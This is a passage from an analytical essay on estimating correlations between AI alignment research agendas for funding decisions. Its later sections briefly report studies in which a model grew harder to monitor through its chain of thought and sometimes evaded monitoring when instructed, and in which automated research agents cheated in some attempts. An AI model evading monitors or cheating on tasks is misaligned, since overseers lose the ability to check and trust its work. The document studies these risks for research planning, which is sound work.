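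Goodman's argument weakens the common-cause model less than it weakens a similarity score, because a shared assumption links agendas roughly as a common ancestor links organisms. He points out that once we name the property two things share, calling them "similar" adds nothing. A funder can accept this and stop using the word. The claim that oversight and control both need A4 (people and weaker systems can judge stronger ones) does not depend on the two agendas being similar overall.

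Naming the assumption also preserves information that a score for each pair loses. Goodman imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Suppose three agendas each have a 0.2 chance of success and every pair has a φ of 0.25. If all three depend on the same assumption, which has a 0.5 chance of holding, they all succeed with probability 0.032. If each pair instead shares a different assumption with a 0.5 chance of holding, as the discs share colours, that probability is 0.064.

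Part of Goodman's objection remains. A pilot has good reason to compare bags by weight, because physics explains why weight matters to an aircraft, and nobody had to compare bags to discover that. But a funder's reasons for thinking that A2 matters come from disputed theories of alignment. Here similarity does seem, as Goodman puts it, "to require for its explanation just what it purports to explain".

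A Bayesian can reply that every prior rests on judgement. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, describe a prior probability distribution as a scientist's initial assessment of the hypotheses. On this view, starting from a theory of what will go wrong is not circular, but it would be a mistake to hide that theory or to count the evidence for it twice.

This is a good answer to the claim that the matrix is illegitimate, but it does not show that the matrix is useful. In a field with plenty of data, people with different priors tend to converge as results come in, but here they may hardly move. Suppose φ for oversight and control is 0.48 under one theory and 0.09 under another, with the marginals from the running example. The most likely outcome under both theories is that both agendas fail. After seeing that outcome, someone who had thought the theories equally likely would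 give the first a probability of only 0.53. The funder will still be relying mostly on the original judgement when the money is spent.

One precaution is to fix the list of features before asking anyone about success. This prevents people from adding or splitting features until the correlations look right, but the original list still depends on a theory.

A second precaution is to build several kernels based on rival theories. Under each theory in the table below, one assumption is doubtful and has a 0.5 chance of holding, while the other three each have a 0.9 chance. The marginals are the same as in the running example, and all the numbers are illustrative.

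| Pair | φ if deception is the main doubt (A2) | φ if time is the main doubt (A3) | φ if judging is the main doubt (A4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Interpretability and oversight | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Interpretability and agent foundations | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Interpretability and control | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Agent foundations and oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
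| Agent foundations and control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three theories give very different values for the first two pairs, but the differences may not affect a decision. For a funder who already backs oversight and needs one agenda to succeed, adding control raises the chance of that by 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the theory, while adding interpretability raises it by 0.11 to 0.14. Control is the better addition under all three theories, mainly because it is more likely to succeed.

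Goodman allows that if many laboratory methods of ordering colours or pitches give closely matching maps, nearness on the map has a good claim to be a standard measure of similarity. That agreement has some value because the methods could have disagreed. The three kernels, by contrast, all return zero for agent foundations and control because they use the same table of which assumptions each agenda needs, and an assumption missing from that table would be missing from all of them. Rival kernels should therefore come from people who also disagree about the table. Even then, the kernels would still depend on theory. A funder can disclose that dependence and measure how much it matters, but can't remove it.

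### Categories that create their own blocks

The Shallow Review's website contains a clear example of circularity that comes from a taxonomy. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which changes a model's internal representations or its word probabilities while it runs, without altering its weights. The review's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers a training method in which developers prompt the model to misbehave mildly, so that it does not learn from mild misbehaviour to behave badly in general.

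The two entries have the same theory of change, word for word, a paragraph of about ten assumptions. These include that progress is generally smooth, that models do not develop into optimisers with goals of their own, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. Both also list the same general approach (engineering) and target case (average).

Any kernel that uses only these fields will give the two agendas a similarity of 1. Suppose a funder multiplies this by 0.8, as suggested earlier for agendas with identical tags, and uses the result as a hidden correlation. If each agenda has a 0.5 chance of success, φ is 0.59 and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.60, compared with 0.75 if they were independent.

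The two entries probably match because of how the survey team filed them. In the survey's Alignment Forum version, Arb Research prints the paragraph only once, as the general theory of change for the whole "Iterative alignment" section, a category it describes as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". The website apparently repeats that paragraph under individual entries, so the identical text is not evidence that anyone examined the two methods separately and found that they needed the same things.

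The classification also obscures links between sections. Arb Research lists activation engineering, which modifies a model's internal activity to steer its outputs, under interpretability. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety entry for pragmatic interpretability includes steering vectors among its tools, but its theory of change and general approach (cognitive) differ from those of activation engineering. A kernel built on these fields would not capture the connection between steering and the interpretability work that uses it. If researchers found that steering stops working on more capable models, both agendas would suffer, but inoculation prompting might not.

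The remedy is to code each agenda from its own papers and to treat inherited text as missing information. An audit of alignment benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models, shows how much this can matter. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had coders score benchmarks on eight aspects of how a model interacts with its users. Chatbot Arena scored above zero on four aspects, while Arena-Hard, which was built by filtering prompts from Chatbot Arena, scored above zero on only one. The Jaccard similarity between these two sets of aspects is 0.25, but it would have been 1 if Arena-Hard had inherited Chatbot Arena's scores.

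Separate coding removes the copied assumptions completely, but the taxonomy still has some effect because someone has to decide where one agenda ends and the next begins. A funder can reduce that effect by repeating the calculation with a few agendas split or merged.

### The same people behind every number

Dung and Mai chose the seven failure modes and decided which techniques were prone to each, including the cells that conflict with their text. The question sheet likewise asks each expert for marginal and conditional probabilities. One person's theory can then shape every number they give, so agreement between those numbers isn't evidence that the theory is right.

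It makes sense to ask the same person for both the marginals and the correlations, since numbers from different people may be incoherent. This consistency is useful when describing one expert's beliefs, but it becomes a problem if a funder treats the correlations as an independent check on the marginals.

It also gives advocates a second way to favour their own agenda. In the first worked example, where agendas A and B had a φ of 0.29, B added 0.15 to the chance of at least one success. If B's advocates persuade the funder that the two are independent, B appears to add 0.21. This makes B look 40% more valuable without any claim that it is more likely to work, so a funder checking for inflated success probabilities might not notice.

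The funder can divide the work among three groups. One marks which assumptions each agenda needs, a second estimates how likely those assumptions are to hold, and a third estimates each agenda's chance of success if its assumptions hold. The common-cause formula turns any set of such answers into a coherent matrix, so dividing the work does not produce inconsistent probabilities.

Outsiders can mark the matrix entries. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' audit, two trained coders who were not authors scored independently of each other, using written definitions. They had to support every score above zero with a quotation and page number, and the authors didn't see the scores until the coders were ready to reconcile them. A trial on two benchmarks revealed two ambiguous definitions, which the team tightened before the coders continued.

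The coders agreed on 92% of the 88 cells in the main audit. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the team also reported Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The audit's κ was 0.85 overall, but only 0.577 on whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests. On that question, coders had to distinguish benchmarks that measure this from those in which it merely comes up. Coders of agendas would have similar trouble separating assumptions that an agenda needs from those that only make its work easier. A funder should therefore report κ for each assumption, because the overall κ can be high even when coders agree poorly on one of them.

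Ideally the coders would also work blind, without seeing success estimates or the names of agendas, laboratories and authors. Vishwarupe and colleagues used blind coding only in a separate experiment, in which the coders read 180 transcripts without knowing which of four set-ups had produced each one. An agenda is harder to disguise than a transcript, because anyone who knows enough to judge what debate, for example, depends on will recognise a description of it. Someone who knows less may miss the assumptions that papers on debate leave unstated.

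High agreement doesn't show that the coders are right. Two careful outsiders working from the website entries for steering and inoculation prompting would agree perfectly that the two agendas share every assumption. High agreement also doesn't show that the definitions cover the right things, since Vishwarupe and colleagues drew their eight dimensions from literature they had selected. Dividing the work and using blind coders reduce the influence of any one person's theory, but all the groups may still have learned about alignment from the same sources.

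### Evidence counted twice

Mayo (2014), a paper in the philosophy of science, describes double-counting as using data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits them, and then using the same data as evidence for it. With agendas, this can happen without anyone noticing.

Suppose a study finds that some models conceal their aims, a result three times as likely if A2 is false as if it is true. An expert who had given A2 a 0.6 chance of being true should lower it to 0.33. If the expert does this before filling in the question sheet and the funder then applies the same study to the expert's answer, the figure falls again, to 0.14. The table shows the effect on the running example.

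| | Before the study | Study counted once | Study counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A2 holds | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Chance that interpretability succeeds | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| φ between interpretability and oversight | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Some philosophers would go further and say that a result that helped set a theory's adjustable parts cannot also count as support for the theory. Steele and Werndl attribute this rule to John Worrall. It belongs to an old dispute over whether predicting data supports a theory more than accommodating them does. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) traces the dispute back to thinkers such as Leibniz and Whewell, who held that it does, and opponents such as Mill and Keynes.

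Steele and Werndl argue that the rule is too strict for a Bayesian. In their example, two formulas each have three unknown constants. Three data points fix the constants in both formulas and favour neither, and a fourth then fits one formula but contradicts the other. Only the fourth point supports a theory here, but that is only because the formulas contain no random error and every version of them is equally probable at the start. In general, one piece of data can both adjust a theory and support it over a rival.

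Kernels predict only probabilities, so the general case applies to them. Suppose two agendas each have a 0.5 chance of success. They are independent under one theory and linked under another, with a φ of either 0.2 or 0.8. On the evidence so far, the two theories are equally likely, as are the two values of φ within the linked theory. Now suppose both agendas fail. The probability of this was 0.25 under independence, 0.30 with a φ of 0.2, and 0.45 with a φ of 0.8. The average under the linked theory is 0.375, so that theory's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Within it, the probability that φ is 0.8 also rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

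Using the failure for both purposes is fine because the funder has applied it only once. It would be a mistake to pick the φ of 0.8 because it fits best and then compare it with independence as if 0.8 had been the prediction all along. This would give the linked theory an exaggerated probability of 0.64. The exaggeration is small here because the funder had only two values to choose from, but it could be much larger for a kernel with seven adjustable weights.

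A dated record of the evidence behind each probability prevents most double-counting. The expert lists the results they took into account, and the funder applies only later ones. The record also includes the kernel and its weights. *Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why dates matter when people compete for credit. If a forecasting site gave points for events that had already happened, newcomers could claim they would have predicted all of them perfectly and outscore the users who had risked points at the time.

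The record can't separate an expert's judgement from what they already knew. Bayesians call a related difficulty the problem of old evidence. Once someone is certain of a fact, learning it again can't change any of their probabilities, even if a new theory explains it well. Eva and Hartmann, in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, offer a solution but report that none so far is considered definitive. Anyone who builds a kernel today, for example, has probably heard of emergent misalignment and can't say reliably what they would have believed without it. The funder can therefore remove double-counting for results that arrive after the record begins, but for earlier results can only disclose what the experts knew.

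### One agenda's tools as another's judge

Even an expert with honest beliefs who never counts evidence twice can get a misleading matrix if one agenda's success is judged using another. This can easily happen with interpretability, because researchers want to use it to check other methods. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes using methods such as RLHF to shape a model's behaviour and interpretability to verify what is going on inside. It suggests that certification bodies could use such checks to validate claims of alignment. Arb Research describes a similar hope for model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training to see whether it has really internalised safe behaviour.

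Suppose interpretability and oversight each have a 0.3 chance of success and are truly independent, and a judge uses interpretability tools to decide whether oversight has worked. If interpretability succeeds, the judge decides correctly. If interpretability fails, the judge approves oversight at some fixed rate, whether or not it has worked.

| Approval rate of failed tools | Measured success rate of oversight | Measured φ with interpretability |
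|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.79 |

The true φ is zero in every row. The measured φ is also zero only when failed tools happen to make oversight appear to succeed as often as it really does. The success definition proposed earlier counts an unclear result as a failure, so the funder would be in the top row if failed tools gave only unclear results. The bottom row is more dangerous because a tool that looks for hidden goals can fail without any sign of failure. It will then find none, and the judge will approve the model. Oversight then appears to succeed mostly when interpretability fails, so it looks like an excellent hedge even though nobody has properly checked it.

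The best remedy is to test each agenda on cases where the builders already know the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does this for an interpretability method. The researchers trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then tested whether explanations of a model's internal features helped a decision-maker tell which kind of model it was. They knew the right answer from the training data, so they didn't need another alignment method to supply it. A funder could test oversight similarly, by planting known errors in a model's work and counting how many human supervisors catch.

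Such tests can still share a judge. In that study, a language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human decision-maker. If the test of oversight relied on the same model, that model's weaknesses would affect both results. Each agenda therefore needs its own judge as well as its own measure, and the test models should preferably come from different teams. Vishwarupe and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to vary the models. A prompt telling a model to help users check its answers raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

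Researchers can remove this circularity for test models with planted flaws. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody knows in advance what is hidden in a deployed system. If interpretability is the only way to look for flaws, the funder can reduce the problem by recording a second verdict based on behaviour alone. Where the two verdicts differ, the funder should keep the outcome for oversight marked as unknown.

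## Testing the matrix against events and against the funding decision

The funder will have spent the money before anyone can compare a covariance matrix with the agendas' final outcomes. In the meantime, the funder can test whether the matrix predicts which earlier results will occur together, and whether it is accurate enough that its likely errors would not change where the money goes.

### Registering milestones in advance

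A milestone is an earlier, checkable result that gives evidence about whether an agenda will ultimately succeed. To test correlations, the funder needs milestones that share a deadline across several agendas, and forecasts of which milestones researchers will meet together. The table gives example milestones for the end of 2027.

| Agenda | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | An outside team finds the planted goal in at least 8 of 20 test models, using only the models' internal activity |
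| Oversight | Reviewers with AI assistance catch at least half of the errors planted in a stronger model's work |
| Control | A named developer's next flagship model scores no lower than its predecessor on a public test of monitorability |
| Agent foundations | Two named referees accept a proof of one of three open problems listed in advance |

Each milestone needs a written definition, like the one for final success, and a rule for cases where no result is published. A developer whose model has become harder to monitor might stop publishing its scores. If the funder then cancels the question, the record will omit a failure. It is safer to state at the start that an unpublished score counts as a miss.

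Public tests make such questions easier to settle. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), along with code for computing the score. Anyone with access to a model's chain of thought can therefore apply the same measure.

The funder then deposits a dated joint forecast from each rival kernel. Four milestones have 16 possible combinations of outcomes, and each forecast gives a probability for every combination. All the kernels should use the same marginal probabilities, so that any difference in their scores comes from the correlations.

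### Scoring a joint forecast

Suppose researchers have a 0.3 chance of meeting each of two milestones. The probability that they meet both is 0.15 under one kernel and 0.09 under another that assumes the milestones are independent.

| Milestones met | First kernel | Second kernel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.67 to 1 for the first |
| Exactly one | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.4 to 1 for the second |
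| Neither | 0.55 | 0.49 | 1.12 to 1 for the first |

Scoring each milestone separately would never distinguish these kernels, because both give every milestone a probability of 0.3. The funder has to score the combination of outcomes instead. The logarithmic score for a combination is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the combination that occurred. The difference between two kernels' scores is the logarithm of the odds in the last column, so the funder can combine the evidence from independent pairs by adding these differences.

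The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, which, as Werner and colleagues explain, means that experts maximise their expected score only by stating their true beliefs. This matters if the funder scores experts as well as kernels. Experts will give different marginals, the probabilities for each milestone on its own. If the funder wants to know who best judged the link between two milestones, it can isolate that part by subtracting the scores for the separate milestones from the joint score. The funder should use this difference only for diagnosis, because an expert rewarded for it could gain by giving bad marginals.

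Some scoring methods for single quantities don't work for combinations of events. Werner and colleagues point out that rules that give credit for a near miss need outcomes with a natural order, which combinations of events lack. For example, nobody can say whether meeting only the oversight milestone is closer to meeting both milestones or to meeting neither.

A single pair provides little evidence about which kernel is right. Even if the first kernel is right, researchers will meet exactly one of the two milestones in 30% of cases, and that result favours the wrong kernel. On average, thirty independent pairs would give odds of only about 3 to 1 for the first kernel, and odds of 10 to 1 would take about sixty pairs.

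Estimating the correlation directly is no easier. The standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − φ²) ÷ √n. With φ at 0.3 and thirty pairs, that is 0.91 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.17, and slightly more for yes/no events as unlikely as these. A measured correlation of 0.3 would therefore be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from zero to above 0.6.

Thirty independent pairs are also hard to find. Four agendas form six pairs, but these aren't independent because each agenda appears in three of them. A list of twenty agendas can supply ten pairs a year with no agenda in common, and even those may all depend on how fast AI progresses that year. Milestones can therefore reveal that a kernel is badly wrong, such as when it treats two agendas as near-duplicates but only one of them keeps meeting its targets, but they can't show whether φ is 0.2 or 0.4.

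### Working back from forecasts to a covariance

A funder can infer a covariance from milestone forecasts even before the results arrive, using a technique called probabilistic inversion. The analyst asks experts about observable results rather than a quantity nobody can observe, then searches for values of that hidden quantity that would produce their answers.

According to Werner and colleagues, the technique began in nuclear safety, where experts refused to assess certain model coefficients directly. In a later study, Kraan and Bedford needed the joint distribution of two coefficients that determine how wide a plume of pollution becomes as it drifts downwind. They asked experts how wide the plume would be at several distances and inferred the joint distribution from the answers.

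The covariance between agendas is a hidden quantity of this kind. Suppose experts give each of the four milestones a 0.3 chance, and the funder also asks them how likely researchers are to meet none. The funder assumes a simple model in which all four milestones depend on one shared condition and are otherwise independent. The table shows the model's predictions for different probabilities of that condition, with each milestone's own chance adjusted to keep its overall chance at 0.3.

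| Chance that the shared condition holds | φ for each pair | Chance that no milestone is met |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

If the experts put the chance of total failure at 0.44, the matching φ is 0.29 and each pair has a 0.15 probability of succeeding together, and the experts never have to estimate a correlation. No φ would match an answer of 0.10, because a shared condition can only raise the chance of total failure above 0.24. The funder would then have to ask whether the experts see the agendas as hedges for one another or were guessing.

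Usually, many different matrices fit the same forecasts. Suppose oversight and control always met their milestones together, interpretability and agent foundations had a φ of 0.64, and the two pairs were independent of each other. The marginals would be the same and the chance of meeting none would again be 0.44, but the matrix would be completely different. Werner and colleagues mention maximum entropy as one way to choose, which means taking the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as the forecasts allow. In this example it gives the same answer as the shared-condition model, a φ of 0.29 for every pair. But maximum entropy is a convention for filling gaps, and the funder can't learn from it which pairs the experts had in mind. The funder would learn more from a separate forecast for the pair that matters most.

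Werner and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well the method works. The method seems most useful as a check on the conditional probabilities from the question sheet. If an expert's forecasts imply a φ of 0.29 and their conditional answers imply 0.05, one of the two needs rechecking.

### Milestones are not final success

The correlation between milestones may differ from the correlation between final successes, because milestones for 2027 concern models much like today's. In the running example, interpretability and control share only A1, the assumption that advanced AI will resemble today's neural networks, and A1 always holds in tests on today's networks. If people can also still judge current models well enough, A4 holds in every test too, and the oversight and control milestones would look independent. Their final successes could still have the φ of 0.43 derived earlier,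 because the assumptions they share could fail for future systems.

Short-term influences can also cause agendas to hit or miss milestones together without affecting whether they ultimately succeed together. A shortage of computing power in 2027 might delay three teams at once but have no effect by 2030. The funder therefore needs to write down which assumptions each milestone tests. Milestones that use the most capable available models, or tasks that the reviewers cannot do themselves, come closer to testing the assumptions in doubt.

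### Two developments of 2026

Several results from 2026 provide evidence about which agendas succeed or fail together. The first concerns monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September, Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests, and calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

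Later work suggests that this was not peculiar to one model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study published in November, examined two proxies for monitorability: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over writing. The study calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

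In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute runs on frontier models before release. It found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

In the matrix, this decline is evidence against A4 and a common cause that lowers the chances of both control and oversight, to the extent that they rely on people or weaker systems reading what a stronger model writes. In the running example, lowering A4's probability from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces control's chance of success from 0.38 to 0.32 and oversight's from 0.20 to 0.17, and raises the φ between them from 0.43 to 0.46. Interpretability doesn't need A4, so its chance stays the same unless the funder also lowers the probability of A2, the assumption that models do not hide their aims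 from inspection. Interpretability could gain if developers respond to the decline by funding methods that look inside the model.

Researchers may be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. These models were prepared for research, so the result may not hold for a frontier system. If it does, control and oversight would rise together as well as fall together, so their covariance would still be positive.

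With Astra's release, training for alignment appeared to improve while monitoring became harder. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. A single release is very thin evidence for a negative correlation, so it gives a funder little reason to treat the two agendas as hedges for each other.

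The second development is the automation of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

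Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers on seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, since the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report a similar result from an earlier project on oversight. Their agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They consider the supply of human researchers the current bottleneck in alignment.

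If that is right, automation raises the chances of every agenda whose progress a test can measure. The chances of pragmatic interpretability and parts of oversight and control would rise together, because the same agents could work on all of them. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study already used interpretability tools, and Anthropic describes how they adjusted a model's internal activity to produce cleaner training examples. Agent foundations would gain less, since it has few benchmarks to improve on. The gain for oversight is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and they count scalable oversight as hard to supervise.

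Automation can also make agendas fail together. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI researchers with the same weights and training data may make more correlated errors than human researchers do. Chen and colleagues' agents converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods.

Suppose two independent agendas each have a 0.3 chance of success, and automation would raise each chance to 0.5 if the agents' work is sound. Suppose also that the work has a 0.2 chance of containing a hidden error that ruins both agendas. With automation, each agenda then has a 0.4 chance of success, and both succeed with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 0.51 to 0.60, but someone who treated the agendas as still independent would expect 0.64.

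The two developments are connected because, if monitoring weakens, every agenda that depends on automated researchers loses some of its protection against bad results. Chen and colleagues searched the agents' records, including their chains of thought, and found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents' misbehaviour still tends to appear in their reasoning, but says that may not be true of future models.

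| Development | Interpretability | Oversight | Control | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning becomes harder to monitor | little change | down | down | little change |
| Training restores monitorability | little change | up | up | little change |
| Agents automate measurable research | up | up in part | up in part | little change |
| Automated research contains shared errors | down | down | down | down if it uses the same agents |

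The entries in this table are judgements made after the events, so they can't count as successful predictions by any kernel. Once someone knows that monitoring became harder, it seems obvious that oversight and control would suffer together, but someone who had expected the opposite could probably have explained that too. The choice of events is also biased, because a search for co-movement tends to miss developments that moved only one agenda or none. The three reports on monitorability overlap, since two come from OpenAI and all three concern the same trend in frontier models. A funder should count them as one piece of evidence and test the updated kernel on the next release.

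### Adding a second agenda to control

To test the matrix against the funding decision, suppose control already has funding, the funder can add one more agenda, all the candidates cost the same, and one success is enough. The table shows the chance of at least one success for each choice, using the marginals from the running example. In the last column, control does not need A4 but has the same overall chance of success.

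| Second agenda | Its own chance | If all are independent | With the shared assumptions | If control does not need A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.202 | 0.508 | 0.424 | 0.489 |
| Interpretability | 0.192 | 0.502 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| Agent foundations | 0.050 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

If the agendas were independent, oversight would be slightly better because it is slightly more likely to succeed. With the shared assumptions, interpretability is better by six percentage points. Oversight can succeed only if A1 and A4 both hold, and control then succeeds 80% of the time. So only a fifth of oversight's successes help this funder, and oversight adds 0.202 × 0.2 = 0.040. When interpretability succeeds, control succeeds only 48% of the time, so interpretability adds 0.192 × 0.52 = 0.100.

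Improving oversight research would not reverse this. Even if oversight were certain to succeed whenever its assumptions held, its marginal probability of success would be 0.288 and it would add only 0.058, bringing the total to 0.442. Agent foundations, with a quarter of oversight's actual chance of success, adds almost as much as oversight does (0.031).

Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. Interpretability is the reserve method here. In the model, if people and weaker systems cannot judge stronger ones, control and oversight both fail, but interpretability's chance of success stays at 0.19.

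The last column shows a rival matrix. A control researcher might object that control can rely on restricting what a model can do, and so doesn't need anyone to judge the model's work. Taylor and colleagues mention that developers use traditional security and network monitoring alongside AI monitors, which partly supports the objection. If the objection is right, control shares only A1 with oversight, the φ between them drops from 0.43 to 0.10, and oversight becomes the better choice by half a percentage point.

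The first matrix recommends interpretability and the rival recommends oversight. Wrongly choosing oversight would lose 0.060, compared with 0.005 for wrongly choosing interpretability. The funder should therefore choose interpretability unless they are more than 92% sure that the rival matrix is right.

The news about monitoring reduces the disagreement further. If A4's probability falls to 0.5, the rival matrix also gives oversight a lower chance of success, and oversight's total drops to 0.471. Interpretability stays at 0.484, so it is now the better choice under both matrices.

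### How much a wrong covariance can cost

For a choice like this one, there is a simple limit on the damage. The chance that at least one of two agendas succeeds is

p(A) + p(B) − p(A) × p(B) − covariance,

so an error in the covariance changes the estimate by exactly the size of the error. If the marginals are right, choosing the wrong second agenda can't cost more than the errors in the two candidates' covariances with control, added together. Assuming independence understates the covariance with control by 0.084 for oversight and 0.018 for interpretability, which sets a limit of 0.102. The actual loss is 0.060, because both errors are in the same direction and partly cancel. If each covariance were within 0.01 of the truth, the loss could not exceed 0.02.

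The marginals may not deserve most of the effort here, even though errors in expected returns have a reputation in finance for doing more harm than errors in covariances (the usual reference is Chopra and Ziemba's 1993 study of financial portfolios). An investor can divide money in any proportion, so a small error in a covariance shifts the proportions a little. The funder in this example buys one whole agenda, so an error either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to another agenda. Investors can also estimate covariances from long records of returns, whereas the funder has only judgement for both kinds of number. In the example, leaving out the correlations was enough to reverse the choice. An error in interpretability's marginal would reverse it only if the true chance were below 0.08, compared with the estimate of 0.19.

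The lesson does hold when the candidates' chances are very different. Agent foundations can add at most 0.05, its chance of success, even if it succeeds only when control fails. Interpretability adds 0.10, so no correlation between control and agent foundations could make agent foundations the better choice.

Wrong beliefs also do less harm if results arrive in time to correct them. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from each result. A mistaken starting belief does harm mostly in the early rounds, before the results outweigh it. A funder of alignment research may get only two or three rounds of grants before the target date, with milestones as the only feedback, and much of the original error will then remain when it makes its last grant.

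Correlated beliefs make each result more informative, because evidence about one agenda changes the estimates for others. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2009) studied how to choose what to measure in this situation. The principle is to pick the measurement expected to most improve the final choice, including through what it implies about unmeasured options. For example, the funder might be able to learn whether one assumption holds before choosing the second agenda.

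| Assumption learned before choosing | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.484 |
| A1. Advanced AI resembles today's neural networks | 0.494 |
| A2. Models do not hide their aims | 0.496 |
| A4. People and weaker systems can judge stronger ones | 0.501 |
| A3. There is enough time | 0.504 |

Learning whether A4 holds helps because the funder would switch to oversight if it did, and learning about A3 helps because the funder would switch if time were short. These gains assume perfect knowledge, so real evidence would be worth less. Even the largest gain is only two percentage points, which limits how much is worth spending on studying the assumptions before making this grant.

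### When to stop refining

A funder should therefore refine a correlation estimate only if some plausible value would change the choice. To check this, the funder can find the value at which the decision switches and ask experts whether the true correlation could lie beyond it. The table gives the switching points for the example, each found by starting from the shared-assumption matrix and changing one number.

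| Number | Current value | The choice changes if it is | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ between oversight and control | 0.43 | below 0.12 | Oversight |
| φ between interpretability and control | 0.10 | above 0.41 | Oversight |
| Chance of A1 | 0.8 | below 0.34 | Agent foundations |
| Chance of A2 | 0.6 | below 0.19 | Agent foundations |
| Chance of A3 | 0.5 | below 0.20 | Oversight |
| Chance of A4 | 0.6 | above 0.87 | Oversight |
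| Oversight's chance if its assumptions hold | 0.7 | no value | |

If experts' estimates of the φ between oversight and control range from 0.25 to 0.55, the funder doesn't need a more precise estimate, because every value in that range leads to the same grant. If they range from 0.05 to 0.50, more work on the estimate might be worthwhile. The most useful question would then be whether control can work when nobody can judge the model's output, since that question separated the two matrices above.

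Only two of the six correlations in the matrix need careful estimates for this decision. The funder already supports control and is adding one other agenda, so the three correlations among the other agendas have no effect, and no correlation between control and agent foundations would make agent foundations worth choosing. With twenty agendas and one already funded, the same reasoning reduces 190 correlations to at most 19.

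Changing one correlation at a time can miss combinations that would change the funding choice. A φ of 0.20 between oversight and control would not change it alone, nor would a φ of 0.30 between interpretability and control, but both together would. Varying the assumptions is therefore safer, because they move several correlations at once, and so is repeating the calculation with any rival matrix.

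A range that crosses the switching point does not by itself justify more research. If the funder thought the two matrices equally likely, learning which was right would raise the chance of success by only 0.0025 on average, because the funder would change its choice only in the case where the choice makes little difference. A workshop of experts could easily cost more than that gain is worth.

The answer also applies only to the current decision. Once interpretability has its grant, a third grant would add 0.024 if it went to oversight and 0.021 if it went to agent foundations. The correlation between interpretability and oversight made no difference before, but these values are close, so it could now change which agenda should get the grant.
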